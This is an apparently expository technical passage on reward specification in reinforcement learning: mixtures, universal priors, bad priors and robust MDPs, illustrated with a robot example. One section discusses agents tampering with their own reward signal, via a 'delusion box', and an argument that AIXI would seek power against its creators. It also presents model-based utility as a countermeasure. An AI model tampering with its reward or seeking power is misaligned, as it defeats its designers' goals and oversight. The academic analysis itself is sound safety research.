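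Designers face another difficulty when they infer rewards from people's choices. A person who watches two short clips of a robot may prefer the one with less reward because it leaves the robot in a better position. Suppose one clip earns 2 and ends in a breakdown, while the other earns 1 and leaves the robot running with an hour to go and an expected future reward of 1.8. The second clip is then worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives conditions under which people's choices between clips follow this sum of reward and expected future reward. Under those conditions, the choices reflect people's beliefs about the future as well as their goals.

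*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates Bowling and colleagues' five axioms from their assumptions about what it means to prefer a policy. One assumption is that policies matter only through the histories they produce, so a designer cannot care what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. The paper treats this assumption as one possible choice and leaves the alternatives to future work.

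### What the reward symbol refers to

In the definitions of Hutter and Schmidhuber, *r<sub>k</sub>* is only an input signal, so the agent can increase its total by interfering with that signal, even if the reward sum expresses the designer's goal exactly. Suppose the two-hour robot could stay at its base and feed the signal for "reward 2" into its own input each hour. It would collect a guaranteed 4, more than the 3.42 it can expect from FAR-FAR, without making any trips. Schmidhuber's requirement that only external inputs may change the reward bits doesn't prevent this, because the false signal arrives as an external input.

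*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an argument by Ring and Orseau that such agents will interfere if they can. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets the agent alter its observations before it receives them. Every reward is 1 with the box, but the average is lower without it, say 0.8. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle, while not using it is worth at most 0.8*P* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that the agent would earn 1 if there were no box. Using the box is therefore better once *P* is above 0.83, and the agent can raise *P* by exploring. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof.

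Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI, Hutter's agent for unknown environments, would arguably seek power to maximize its reward, even to its creators' detriment, whatever form of reward those creators chose. They cite a related paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*.

The conclusion holds only if the agent has an action that reaches the signal, discovers what that action does, and looks far enough ahead. If getting control of the signal takes 10 cycles without reward and then yields 1 per cycle instead of 0.8, it is worthwhile only if γ<sup>10</sup> exceeds 0.8, which requires γ above about 0.978. An agent with γ = 0.95 would leave the signal alone. The agent must also choose its actions by maximizing the reward sum. The two-line program that sends the robot FAR twice would never interfere with the signal, even if its designer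 judged it by the reward it collected.

Hibbard's alternative is to define utility over the state of the world as the agent models it. The agent first uses its history *h* to find the most probable model *q* of its environment. It then averages the utility over the sequences of hidden states *z* that the model considers possible:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The inputs now serve as evidence about the state. In one of his two examples, a hidden switch keeps its position for four cycles and then moves to a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. It can observe the switch, but it can also overwrite this observation with any value. If it watches the switch, it is right in three cycles out of four and half the time in the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites the observation, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent whose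 utility depended on the *observed* position would overwrite the observation every time and score 1.

This approach requires the designer to describe the switch, or a patient's health, before the agent has learned a model that contains either. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may not match anything in the model, so the approach needs prior assumptions about the environment. He also gives two examples rather than a general proof. In a deterministic environment that the agent already models perfectly, a false observation does not disadvantage the agent, because it no longer needs observations.

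Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward sum with a continuous utility function of the whole history. This permits a utility like Hibbard's but doesn't guarantee one, since the sum of the received signals is also a function of the history. Hibbard's utility can be defined on the history because the history includes the agent's own actions. If an agent has overwritten its observations, the history includes the actions that did so, and the agent can use its model to account for them.

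## How knowledge of the environment's probabilities enters

Expected future reward is an average weighted by the environment's probabilities, so someone has to supply them. The two-hour robot example needed only the probability *b* = 0.1 that a FAR trip ends in a breakdown. A designer may know more than that, or much less. The table starts with a complete specification and ends with one that assumes almost nothing.

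| The designer specifies | For the robot | The utility formula gives each policy |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic behaviour | exactly which FAR trips would end in a breakdown | its actual total |
| a distribution μ | *b* is 0.1 | one expected total |
| μ with a hidden state | *b* depends on ice that the robot cannot see | one expected total for each belief about the ice |
| a set *M* of distributions | *b* is between 0.1 and 0.4 | a separate expected total for each member |
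| a set *M* with weights | *b* is 0.1 or 0.4, with equal weight | one expected total, averaged over the members |
| all computable environments, with weights | any program might be producing the responses | one expected total, which no program can calculate exactly |

In a fully known deterministic environment, there is nothing to average. Hutter points out that a designer can then find the best policy in advance by checking every possible behaviour, as long as the numbers of actions, observations and cycles are finite. He adds that assuming such an environment is unrealistic and makes the whole problem trivial.

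With a known μ, each policy has exactly one expected total, so comparing two policies means comparing two numbers.

### Hidden states and beliefs

Suppose breakdowns depend on ice. A FAR trip ends in a breakdown with probability 0.4 on an icy road and 0.1 on a clear one. The road is icy on half of all days, and its condition doesn't change during the robot's two hours. The robot cannot see the ice, but each morning a sensor reads "ice" or "clear" and is right 80% of the time.

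This is a POMDP, so the robot acts on a belief β, which gives each hidden state *z* a probability. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief is

$$\beta'(z')=\frac{P(o\mid z')\,\sum_z P(z'\mid z,a)\,\beta(z)}{P(o\mid\beta,a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state under the old belief. The factor *P*(*o* | *z′*) then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

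Out of 100 mornings, the sensor reads "ice" on 40 icy ones and 10 clear ones, so after this reading the robot's belief in ice is 40/50 = 0.8. FAR-FAR has an expected total of 3.42 on a clear road and 1.92 on an icy one, which averages to 0.2 × 3.42 + 0.8 × 1.92 = 2.22. NEAR-FAR averages 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2.32, so the robot should go NEAR first. If the sensor reads "clear", the belief in ice is 0.2 and FAR-FAR is better, averaging 3.12 against 2.68 for NEAR-FAR.

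The road's condition was fixed here, so the prediction step had no effect. If an icy road thawed within the hour with probability 0.25, that step would lower the belief in ice from 0.8 to 0.6 before the next observation.

### A set of possible distributions

The designer of the ice robot still knows a lot, including how often the road freezes and how often the sensor is wrong. Now suppose the robot is a new model, and all its manufacturer can guarantee is that *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The set *M* has one member for each value in that range, and each plan's expected total is a function of *b*:

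| Plan | Expected total | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR-FAR | 2(1 − *b*)(2 − *b*) | 3.42 | 1.92 |
| NEAR-FAR | 3 − 2*b* | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| FAR-NEAR | 3(1 − *b*) | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| NEAR-NEAR | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

FAR-FAR and NEAR-FAR have equal totals at *b* = 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29). FAR-FAR is better below that value and NEAR-FAR is better above it. Which plan has the higher utility is undefined until the designer adds a rule for handling the different members of *M*.

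One rule counts a plan as better only if it is better under every member. NEAR-FAR then beats FAR-NEAR and NEAR-NEAR, but neither NEAR-FAR nor FAR-FAR beats the other. Another rule averages over the members, which requires a weight for each. A designer could also compare each plan under the member that is worst for it, which favours NEAR-FAR, 2.2 against 1.92.

The 2006 version of the Gödel machine leaves this choice open. Schmidhuber's sample theorem about future inputs holds "for every μ in *M*", but his target theorem compares two values of *u* and has no such quantifier. If μ is a symbol about which the axioms state only that it belongs to *M*, the machine ends up with the every-member rule. Its proofs cannot use any property that some members lack, so whatever it proves about μ holds for all of them. A machine that starts with either FAR-FAR or NEAR-FAR can't prove that it should switch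 to the other.

This default also prevents the machine from learning *b*. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 test trips under supervision and breaks down on 100 of them. This record strongly suggests that *b* is close to 0.1, but it is also possible, though extremely improbable, with *b* = 0.4. It therefore contradicts no member of *M*, and the machine still cannot prove that *b* is below 0.29. Only a response that is impossible under a member can rule that member out. For the machine to learn *b* from such records, the designer has to add a way to count a record's improbability under a member as evidence against that member.

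### Weights and updating

The usual addition is a prior, which gives each member of *M* a weight before any observation. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, takes a finite or countable set *M*, gives each member ν a positive weight *w*<sub>ν</sub> so that the weights add up to 1, and replaces the unknown μ with the *mixture*

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)=\sum_{\nu\in M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n).$$

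Because a policy's value is a sum over histories weighted by their probabilities, averaging the probabilities also averages the values:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_{\nu\in M}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi .$$

Suppose the designer considers only *b* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4 and gives each a weight of ½. FAR-FAR is then worth ½ × 3.42 + ½ × 1.92 = 2.67, and NEAR-FAR is worth ½ × 2.8 + ½ × 2.2 = 2.5, so FAR-FAR is better. It is better whenever the weight on *b* = 0.1 is above about 0.31.

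Using the average breakdown probability, 0.25, gives a slightly different answer. A robot that certainly had *b* = 0.25 would expect 2.625 from FAR-FAR. The mixture gives 2.67 because a safe first trip is evidence that *b* is low, which makes a safe second trip more likely. After a history *h*, the weight of ν becomes

$$w_\nu(h)=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}.$$

A first FAR trip is safe with probability 0.9 if *b* = 0.1 and 0.6 if *b* = 0.4, so under the mixture it is safe with probability 0.75. After a safe trip, the weight on *b* = 0.1 is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6. A second trip is then safe with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Working backwards gives 0.75 × (2 + 2 × 0.78) = 2.67, the same value as before.

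More data shifts the weights much further. The record of 1,000 test trips with 100 breakdowns, which proved nothing under the every-member rule, multiplies the odds in favour of *b* = 0.1 by about 10<sup>98</sup>.

Past trips are evidence about *b*, so the best action can depend on them as well as on the robot's current state. This is why, as Hutter notes, a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP. The calculation is the same as for the ice robot, with *b* as a hidden state that never changes. But the designer chose the ½ for the new model by judgement, whereas the ½ for ice came from weather records.

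Hutter also proves that an agent with a mixture never expects more reward than it would if it were told the true member before acting. A robot that learned *b* in advance would choose FAR-FAR for 3.42 or NEAR-FAR for 2.2, depending on *b*. The average is 2.81, which is 0.14 more than the robot expects without knowing *b*.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The Gödel machine that assumed *b* = 0.1 when the truth was 0.4 switched to FAR-FAR and averaged 1.92 instead of 2.2, a loss of 0.28. The opposite mistake leads to a larger loss. A robot that assumes 0.4 when the truth is 0.1 chooses NEAR-FAR and averages 2.8 instead of 3.42, a loss of 0.62. If the assumed and true values are both below 0.29, the robot still chooses the right plan and loses nothing.

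A robot with only one μ cannot discover such an error, because it has to treat each breakdown as bad luck, however many there are. Weights don't help if the truth is missing from *M*, because updating multiplies each old weight by a number, so a weight of zero stays zero. Suppose *M* contains only *b* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, and the true value is 0.4. After many test trips, the robot would be almost certain of 0.2, the closer of the two, and would still choose FAR-FAR.

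Hutter's results about mixtures therefore assume that the true environment is in *M*. A designer who knows little about the environment has reason to make *M* as large as possible.

### Priors for an almost unknown environment

Hutter remarks that putting every conceivable environment into *M* leads at best to negative results. He instead assumes that the environment has some structure that a program can describe, and includes all such environments. Each environment ν gets a weight proportional to 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, where *K*(ν) is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about a thousandth of the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Hutter presents this weighting as a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. AIXI is the agent that maximizes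 its expected reward under the resulting *universal mixture* (whose probabilities can add up to less than 1).

For pure prediction, this prior works remarkably well. It extends a method that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s for predicting sequences of symbols. Take a sequence of bits that some program generates, and let ξ(*x<sub>t</sub>*) be the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to the bit that actually comes next. Hutter derives

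$$-\sum_t\ln\xi(x_t)\;\le\;K\ln 2,$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Each time the prior gives the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less, it uses up at least ln 2 of this total. That can happen at most *K* times, so if a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the prior fails to favour the right bit at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. If the sequence involves chance, the predicted probabilities still converge to the true ones, provided that a program can compute the true ones.

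No program can compute *K* or the universal mixture exactly. Schmidhuber introduced the Speed Prior in 2002 as an alternative, which *The New AI* describes as based on the fastest way of computing an object instead of the shortest. The prior's central assumption is that the data that no method can compute within *t* steps have a total probability at most proportional to 1/*t*. With this prior, a program can calculate predictions to any desired accuracy. But running every program for every amount of time is impractical, so *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a restricted, fixed-length version.

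As an environment axiom, the Speed Prior assumes that an unknown deterministic program controls when the robot breaks down. Suppose the robot has made nine safe trips and two programs fit this record. One makes the robot break down on every tenth trip, and the other simulates a century of weather to decide which trips fail. The Speed Prior gives the slower program far less weight, even if its code is short. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues that as a history grows, its only probable continuations are those that fast programs produce.

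The Speed Prior also makes long futures improbable. It is based on a procedure that runs programs in phases, and it assumes that the history has at most a 50% probability of continuing beyond what the current phase can compute. An agent that adds up its rewards under this assumption therefore gives less weight to distant ones, even without explicit discounting.

### What a mixture guarantees

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every member of *M* and better in at least one. Hutter proves that the policy with the highest value under a mixture is always Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average would be higher because all the weights are positive, which contradicts the first policy having the highest average.

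Pareto optimality is a weak condition. If the only environments are *b* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, FAR-FAR and NEAR-FAR are both Pareto optimal, so the property doesn't help to choose between them. Hutter's stronger version, *balanced* Pareto optimality, requires that any other policy's weighted gains in some environments be no larger than its weighted losses in the others. Switching from FAR-FAR to NEAR-FAR gains 0.28 if *b* = 0.4 and loses 0.62 if *b* = 0.1, so with equal weights the loss is larger.

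Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average as the agent's lifetime grows, whichever member of *M* is the true environment. He proves that if some policy is self-optimizing for a given *M*, the policy that maximizes value under the mixture is too.

Suppose a breakdown takes four hours to repair instead of ending the robot's life. If the robot always goes FAR, its average reward per hour is 2(1 − *b*)/(1 + 4*b*). That is 1.29 if *b* = 0.1 and 0.46 if *b* = 0.4, while NEAR always yields 1, so a robot with a long life needs to find out which value is true. It can do so by making test trips, and any reward it loses on them is negligible over a long enough life.

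Hutter proves that self-optimizing policies exist for all *ergodic* MDPs, in which some policy keeps returning to every state. His proof uses a simple policy that, in a lifetime of *m* cycles, acts at random for about *m*<sup>2/3</sup> cycles, estimates the probabilities, and then follows the policy that is best according to its estimates. In a million cycles, it would act at random for about 10,000, or 1%. The result also holds for discounted rewards if the effective horizon keeps growing, but not for geometric discounting, where the horizon stays fixed.

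The original robot isn't covered, because it never leaves the *broken* state. An extreme example in Hutter's work has two environments and two possible first actions. In one environment, the first action "0" brings a reward of 1 in every cycle and "1" brings no reward in any cycle. The rewards are swapped in the other. No policy does well in both environments, so no prior can produce such a policy.

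Even without such traps, acting can be much harder than predicting. Suppose only one of the roughly one million possible 20-bit codes earns a reward. Whatever order an agent tries the codes in, the right one comes last in some environment. Hutter concludes that an agent's number of errors can grow like 2<sup>*K*</sup>, while a predictor's grows only like *K*.

### How bad priors weaken the guarantees

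In 2003, Hutter counted the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines each program's length, among the "unimportant details" of AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this choice can determine everything AIXI does. For prediction, switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. There is no such result for agents, because an agent's prior also affects which observations it makes.

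The main example is the *dogmatic prior*, defined for any computable policy π and a small number ε. It assigns half its weight to an environment that matches an ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. It assigns a weight of ε/2 to the ordinary mixture. This is a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment still has positive weight.

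Suppose a long-lived robot's rewards are halved so that they lie between 0 and 1, and the dogma is "always go NEAR", with ε = 0.1. The punishing environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so going FAR is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09 per cycle, even if the ordinary mixture gave the maximum reward of 1 forever. Going NEAR earns 0.5, so the robot goes NEAR. Both environments predict the same responses to going NEAR, so their weights never change. The robot learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it never finds out whether FAR is dangerous.

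In a prediction task, the dogma could be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI would follow it, although random guessing gets half right. The threat works only on an agent that looks ahead, so AIXI succeeds at this task with a horizon of one cycle.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime. It makes the responses independent of the actions throughout the agent's life, so all policies have the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

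Pareto optimality does not rule out bad policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments. If some rival were at least as good as policy π in every environment and better in at least one, the two would choose different actions after some history. A program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever for π's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that randomize.

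Under the every-member rule, a Gödel machine whose only axiom about the environment is that μ is computable would have to prove that a rewrite is better in all computable environments. For any rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, some computable environment gives less reward after the change, so if all reward comes from the environment, the target theorem is never true. The weakest environment axiom that Schmidhuber suggests is therefore useless without a prior.

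Leike and Hutter concede that the Turing machines behind these priors should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. An obvious test is whether a short program can translate between the machine behind the prior and a standard one. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the program for one direction is at most 4 bits long, and the length for the other direction depends partly on how complex the dogma is, so a simple dogma is hard to exclude. The test also requires somebody to choose the standard machine.

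Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, as the agent BayesExp does. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible value approaches zero in every computable environment, whatever the prior, but it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The criterion of a vanishing average shortfall is also easy to meet in a trap, where nothing the agent does makes any difference. In ergodic MDPs, however, even a badly chosen prior does no lasting harm if the effective horizon grows without limit.

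### Chance or belief

What it means to "know" μ depends on how probability is interpreted. For an objectivist, *b* = 0.1 is a fact about the robot, like its weight, and about one in ten trips in a long series would end in a breakdown. For a subjectivist, it is somebody's degree of belief that the next trip will end in a breakdown. The calculations are the same under both interpretations.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, derive subjective probabilities from preferences. They consider a decision maker who may accept or reject *contracts*, each of which pays or costs a certain amount for each possible event. They call the decision maker rational under four conditions:

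1. Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when the reverse contract is rejectable.
3. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable.
4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and one that loses in every case is not.

There is therefore exactly one set of probabilities for which the decision maker accepts every contract with a positive expected value and rejects every contract with a negative one. The proof is geometric. With two events, such as a safe trip and a breakdown, each contract is a point in a plane. Under the conditions, the acceptable points fill one side of a straight line through the origin, whose slope gives the probabilities. If the designer is indifferent about a contract that pays 1 after a safe trip and costs 9 after a breakdown, her probability of a breakdown is 0.1.

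For a reactive environment, Sunehag and Hutter treat the results of two actions as two separate environments, so each action has its own set of probabilities. For a series of decisions, they treat choosing a whole policy as a single choice. The beliefs they derive are probabilities of future responses given the history and the planned actions, the same form as μ in the value formula.

The first condition matters most. A designer who will say only that *b* is between 0.1 and 0.4 violates it. Suppose a contract pays 1 after a safe trip and costs *x* after a breakdown. She can accept contracts with *x* up to 1.5, which don't lose on average for any *b* in her range, and reject those with *x* above 9, which lose on average for every *b* in her range. She has no opinion on those in between. Sunehag and Hutter require an opinion on every contract because they want an agent that can take on any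 task, but they concede that an agent with a single task may need only qualitative beliefs. The two-hour robot, for example, only needs to know whether *b* is below 0.29. They also acknowledge that theories of this kind describe human behaviour poorly, and recommend them as a standard for designing agents.

On the objective reading, "μ is known" is a claim about the world that test trips can refute. When the designer knows only *M*, FAR-FAR still has one true expected total between 1.92 and 3.42, but she doesn't know it. If *b* is either 0.1 or 0.4, the true total can't be the 2.67 from the mixture. A large fleet of robots that share the same *b* would average either 3.42 or 1.92.

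If μ is interpreted subjectively, a designer with complete preferences always knows it, because it summarizes which bets she is willing to make. Any set *M* she considers therefore has weights, so 2.67 is the expected total and the target theorem needs no extra rule. But a proof that a rewrite has higher utility then shows only that the rewrite is better according to her beliefs.

Solomonoff's convergence result connects the two readings. If objective probabilities exist and a program can compute them, then beliefs that start from the universal prior approach them along the history that actually occurs, though this may take longer than the agent has. The two-hour robot sees the result of at most one trip before its last decision. If that trip is safe, the robot's probability of a safe trip rises only from 0.75 to 0.78, when the true figure is either 0.9 or 0.6.

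## Worst-case future reward

If a designer knows only that *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and doesn't want to weight the values in that range, they can compare plans by their worst case instead. Schmidhuber allows the Gödel machine to maximize worst-case future reward, but that phrase can mean two quantities.

### Worst outcome and worst distribution

The *worst outcome* of a policy is the lowest future reward it could receive in any possible history, however unlikely. The *worst distribution* is the member of *M* under which the policy's expected future reward is lowest. Write *W*(π) for the reward in the worst outcome and *V<sub>M</sub>*(π) for the expected reward under the worst distribution. Then

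$$W(\pi)=\min_{h\text{ possible under }\pi}G(h),\qquad V_M(\pi)=\min_{\nu\in M}V^\pi_\nu .$$

*W* is a minimum over histories, so it requires only a list of what can happen, without probabilities. *V<sub>M</sub>* is a minimum over averages, so it requires the probabilities in each member of *M*. The two criteria favour different plans for the two-hour robot, and neither favours the plan with the highest expected total at *b* = 0.1:

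| Plan | Expected total, *b* = 0.1 | Worst distribution, *b* from 0.1 to 0.4 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR-FAR | **3.42** | 1.92 | 0 |
| NEAR-FAR | 2.80 | **2.20** | 1 |
| FAR-NEAR | 2.70 | 1.80 | 0 |
| NEAR-NEAR | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2** |

An average is never below the lowest number in it, so *V<sub>M</sub>* is never below *W*. The gap between them depends on *M*. If *M* has only one member, *V<sub>M</sub>* is the ordinary expected value. If *b* could be anything from 0 to 1, every plan with a FAR trip would have its lowest expected value at *b* = 1, and *V<sub>M</sub>* would equal *W* for all four plans.

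Replacing the average in the Bellman equation with a minimum over the possible next states gives the plan with the best worst outcome. In the last hour, NEAR gives 1 and FAR gives 0. In the first hour, NEAR gives 1 + 1 = 2 and FAR still gives 0, because the robot could break down immediately. Chess programs likewise take the minimum over the opponent's possible replies.

Because *W* ignores probabilities, NEAR-NEAR would still rank first if only one FAR trip in a billion ended in a breakdown. If NEAR trips carried the same tiny risk, all plans would tie with a worst outcome of 0. The worst outcome is most useful when the environment's rules strictly limit what can happen, as in chess.

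### The robust MDP

A *robust MDP* is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. In their survey, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game. The agent picks actions to increase its reward, and an imaginary opponent called *nature* picks probabilities from the set to reduce it. If 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of distributions allowed for action *a* in state *s*, the robust Bellman equation is

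$$V_n(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\bigl[R(s,a,s')+V_{n-1}(s')\bigr],\qquad V_0(s)=0.$$

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum. For the two-hour robot, the worst case is *b* = 0.4 in both hours, so the robot should go NEAR and then FAR, for a worst-case reward of 2.2. This is the same result as when *b* is known to be 0.4.

Finding the worst distribution for a fixed policy can be formulated as an MDP. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) constructs one in which nature is the decision maker, its actions are the permitted probabilities, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. This works only if nature can choose separately in each state, as the decision maker in an ordinary MDP can.

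That freedom can make the worst-case value much lower. Suppose an agent has no choices to make, and its reward in each cycle is either 0 or 1. The reward is 1 with probability *p* in cycle 1 and with probability 1 − *p* in cycle 2, where *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If *p* has the same value in both cycles, the expected total is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, whatever *p* is. But the robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each cycle, using *p* = 0.1 in cycle 1 and *p* = 0.9 in cycle 2, so it gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

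The separate minimum is correct if the set is *rectangular*, which means that the probabilities at each state vary independently of those at the others. Formally, the set is a product of one set per state, just as a rectangle is the product of its two sides. There are two versions:

- A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the probabilities also vary independently between actions in the same state. The equation above assumes this version.
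- A set is *s-rectangular* if the only links are between actions in the same state. In one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, the probability of moving to a certain state is always twice as high with one action as with another.

If the set is only s-rectangular, the agent may have to randomize, so the maximum in the Bellman equation is taken over probability distributions over actions instead of single actions.

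The two-hour robot's *b* is the same in both hours, so its set isn't rectangular if we treat each hour as a separate state. The equation still gives the right answer because *b* = 0.4 is the worst value in both hours, so letting *b* change between hours wouldn't lower the worst-case reward.

### Fixed once or chosen anew

If an agent visits the same state repeatedly, the designer also has to decide whether nature may change its choice between visits. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls the uncertainty *static* if nature chooses all the probabilities once, at the start, and *dynamic* if it chooses again at every visit.

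The agent can learn from experience only if the uncertainty is static. In a simplified version of an example by Grand-Clément, an agent chooses between two doors in each of ten rounds. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the rewarding door never changes, the agent can pick a door at random in the first round, see the reward, and choose correctly in the other nine. Its expected total is ½ + 9 = 9.5, whichever door has the reward. If nature can swap the doors before every round, the agent learns nothing about the second round from the first, and it can do no better than toss a coin each time.

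| When nature places the reward | The agent's best policy | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| once, before round 1 | choose at random, then use what it learned | 9.5 |
| before every round | toss a coin every round | 5 |
| after seeing the agent's choice in each round | any policy | 0 |

The last row shows that it also matters whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. In a different example, Suilen and colleagues calculate an expected reward of 75 if nature doesn't see the action and 55 if it does.

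Suppose the designer expands the two-member set of distributions in the door example to include every mixture of them, so that the first door may give the reward with any probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Then *p* could be ½, which makes the doors equally good and leaves nothing useful to learn. The agent's guaranteed average drops to 5 even though *p* never changes. This illustrates a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes, which applies to rewards with geometric discounting. If an s-rectangular set contains all its mixtures and its boundary, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and the best worst-case value is the same whether or not the agent knows the probabilities in advance.

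Fixed probabilities are appropriate when the true ones are constant but unknown. The robot's breakdown probability depends on its parts and the road, and it doesn't change from hour to hour just because the designer doesn't know it. Choosing the probabilities anew is appropriate when an opponent can adapt, such as a trader who profits from another trader's losses. It also gives a cautious estimate for conditions that drift for unrelated reasons. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Garud Iyengar, who introduced the distinction in 2005, as saying that the static model is the appropriate one when the aim is to limit the effect of estimation errors. He still used the dynamic model because finding the best policy for the static one is NP-hard.

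The substitution is safe because nature can keep the same choice even when it is allowed to change it, so the dynamic value is never higher than the static one. Iyengar also proved that the two are equal if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Nature then faces the same problem each time the agent returns to a state, so it gains nothing by changing its choice.

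### The case for the worst distribution

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for people who rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*.

Suppose an urn contains black and white balls, and the share *p* of black balls is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A bet on black pays 1 with probability *p*, and a bet on white pays 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Each bet has a worst-case expected payment of 0.1, so someone who ranks options by their worst-case expected payment is indifferent between them. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, her expected payment is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. She therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet.

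Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition forbids this preference. If black and white are equally good, mixing each of them with white must leave the results equally good, so the coin toss can be worth no more than the bet on white alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker conditions:

1. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the person prefers, *provided that the third option doesn't depend on the unknown facts*. A certain payment of ½ qualifies, but a bet on white doesn't.
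2. If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

These conditions, together with some standard ones such as being able to compare any two options, hold exactly when the person maximizes her lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

The theorem derives this set from the designer's preferences, so it doesn't imply that she should use the manufacturer's range of 0.1 to 0.4. Her choices might correspond to a narrower range or a single value of *b*. The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, and a designer who finds the coin toss attractive has a reason to adopt it.

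The rule also settles the contracts on which the designer in Sunehag and Hutter's framework had no opinion, which pay 1 after a safe trip and cost between 1.5 and 9 after a breakdown. She now refuses each of these contracts and its reverse, because either could lose on average. This violates Sunehag and Hutter's second condition, but it gives her a definite answer in every case.

A more practical argument is that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's true expected reward, provided the true distribution is in *M*. For any *b* between 0.1 and 0.4, a large fleet of robots that go NEAR-FAR will average at least 2.2, up to sampling error. A single robot may still earn only 1, because the bound applies to the average, not to each outcome.

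The guarantee also applies to sets estimated from data. Grand-Clément states that if a method produces a set containing the true probabilities in at least, say, 95% of cases, the resulting policy's expected reward is at least its calculated worst-case value in at least 95% of cases. With 100 breakdowns in 1,000 test trips, a standard 95% interval for *b* runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. The worst-case value is then 3.31 for FAR-FAR and 2.76 for NEAR-FAR, so the robot should go FAR both times.

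A set of distributions can also describe the parts of an environment that nobody can model precisely. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it shares the house with people, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier. A set of distributions can leave their behaviour open, so the true environment only has to stay within certain limits, whereas Hutter's guarantees for mixtures require *M* to contain a complete description of it.

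### Objections and replies

Critics object that the rule is too cautious. If *b* is between 0.1 and 0.4, the robot behaves exactly as if *b* were known to be 0.4, although wrongly assuming 0.4 loses more reward than wrongly assuming 0.1. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so planning as though it always blew in the worst direction may be too pessimistic.

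Rectangular sets make this problem worse. Suppose a designer estimates ten unrelated probabilities, and each has a 5% chance of being close to the bad end of its range. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are that close at once is about one in ten trillion, yet the rule optimizes for that case. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proposes limiting nature by making the probabilities in different states depend on the same few uncertain factors. In the two-cycle example, *p* is such a factor, and keeping it the same in both cycles raises the worst case from 0.2 to 1. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the set of factors, there is an efficient way to find the best policy, which doesn't need to randomize.

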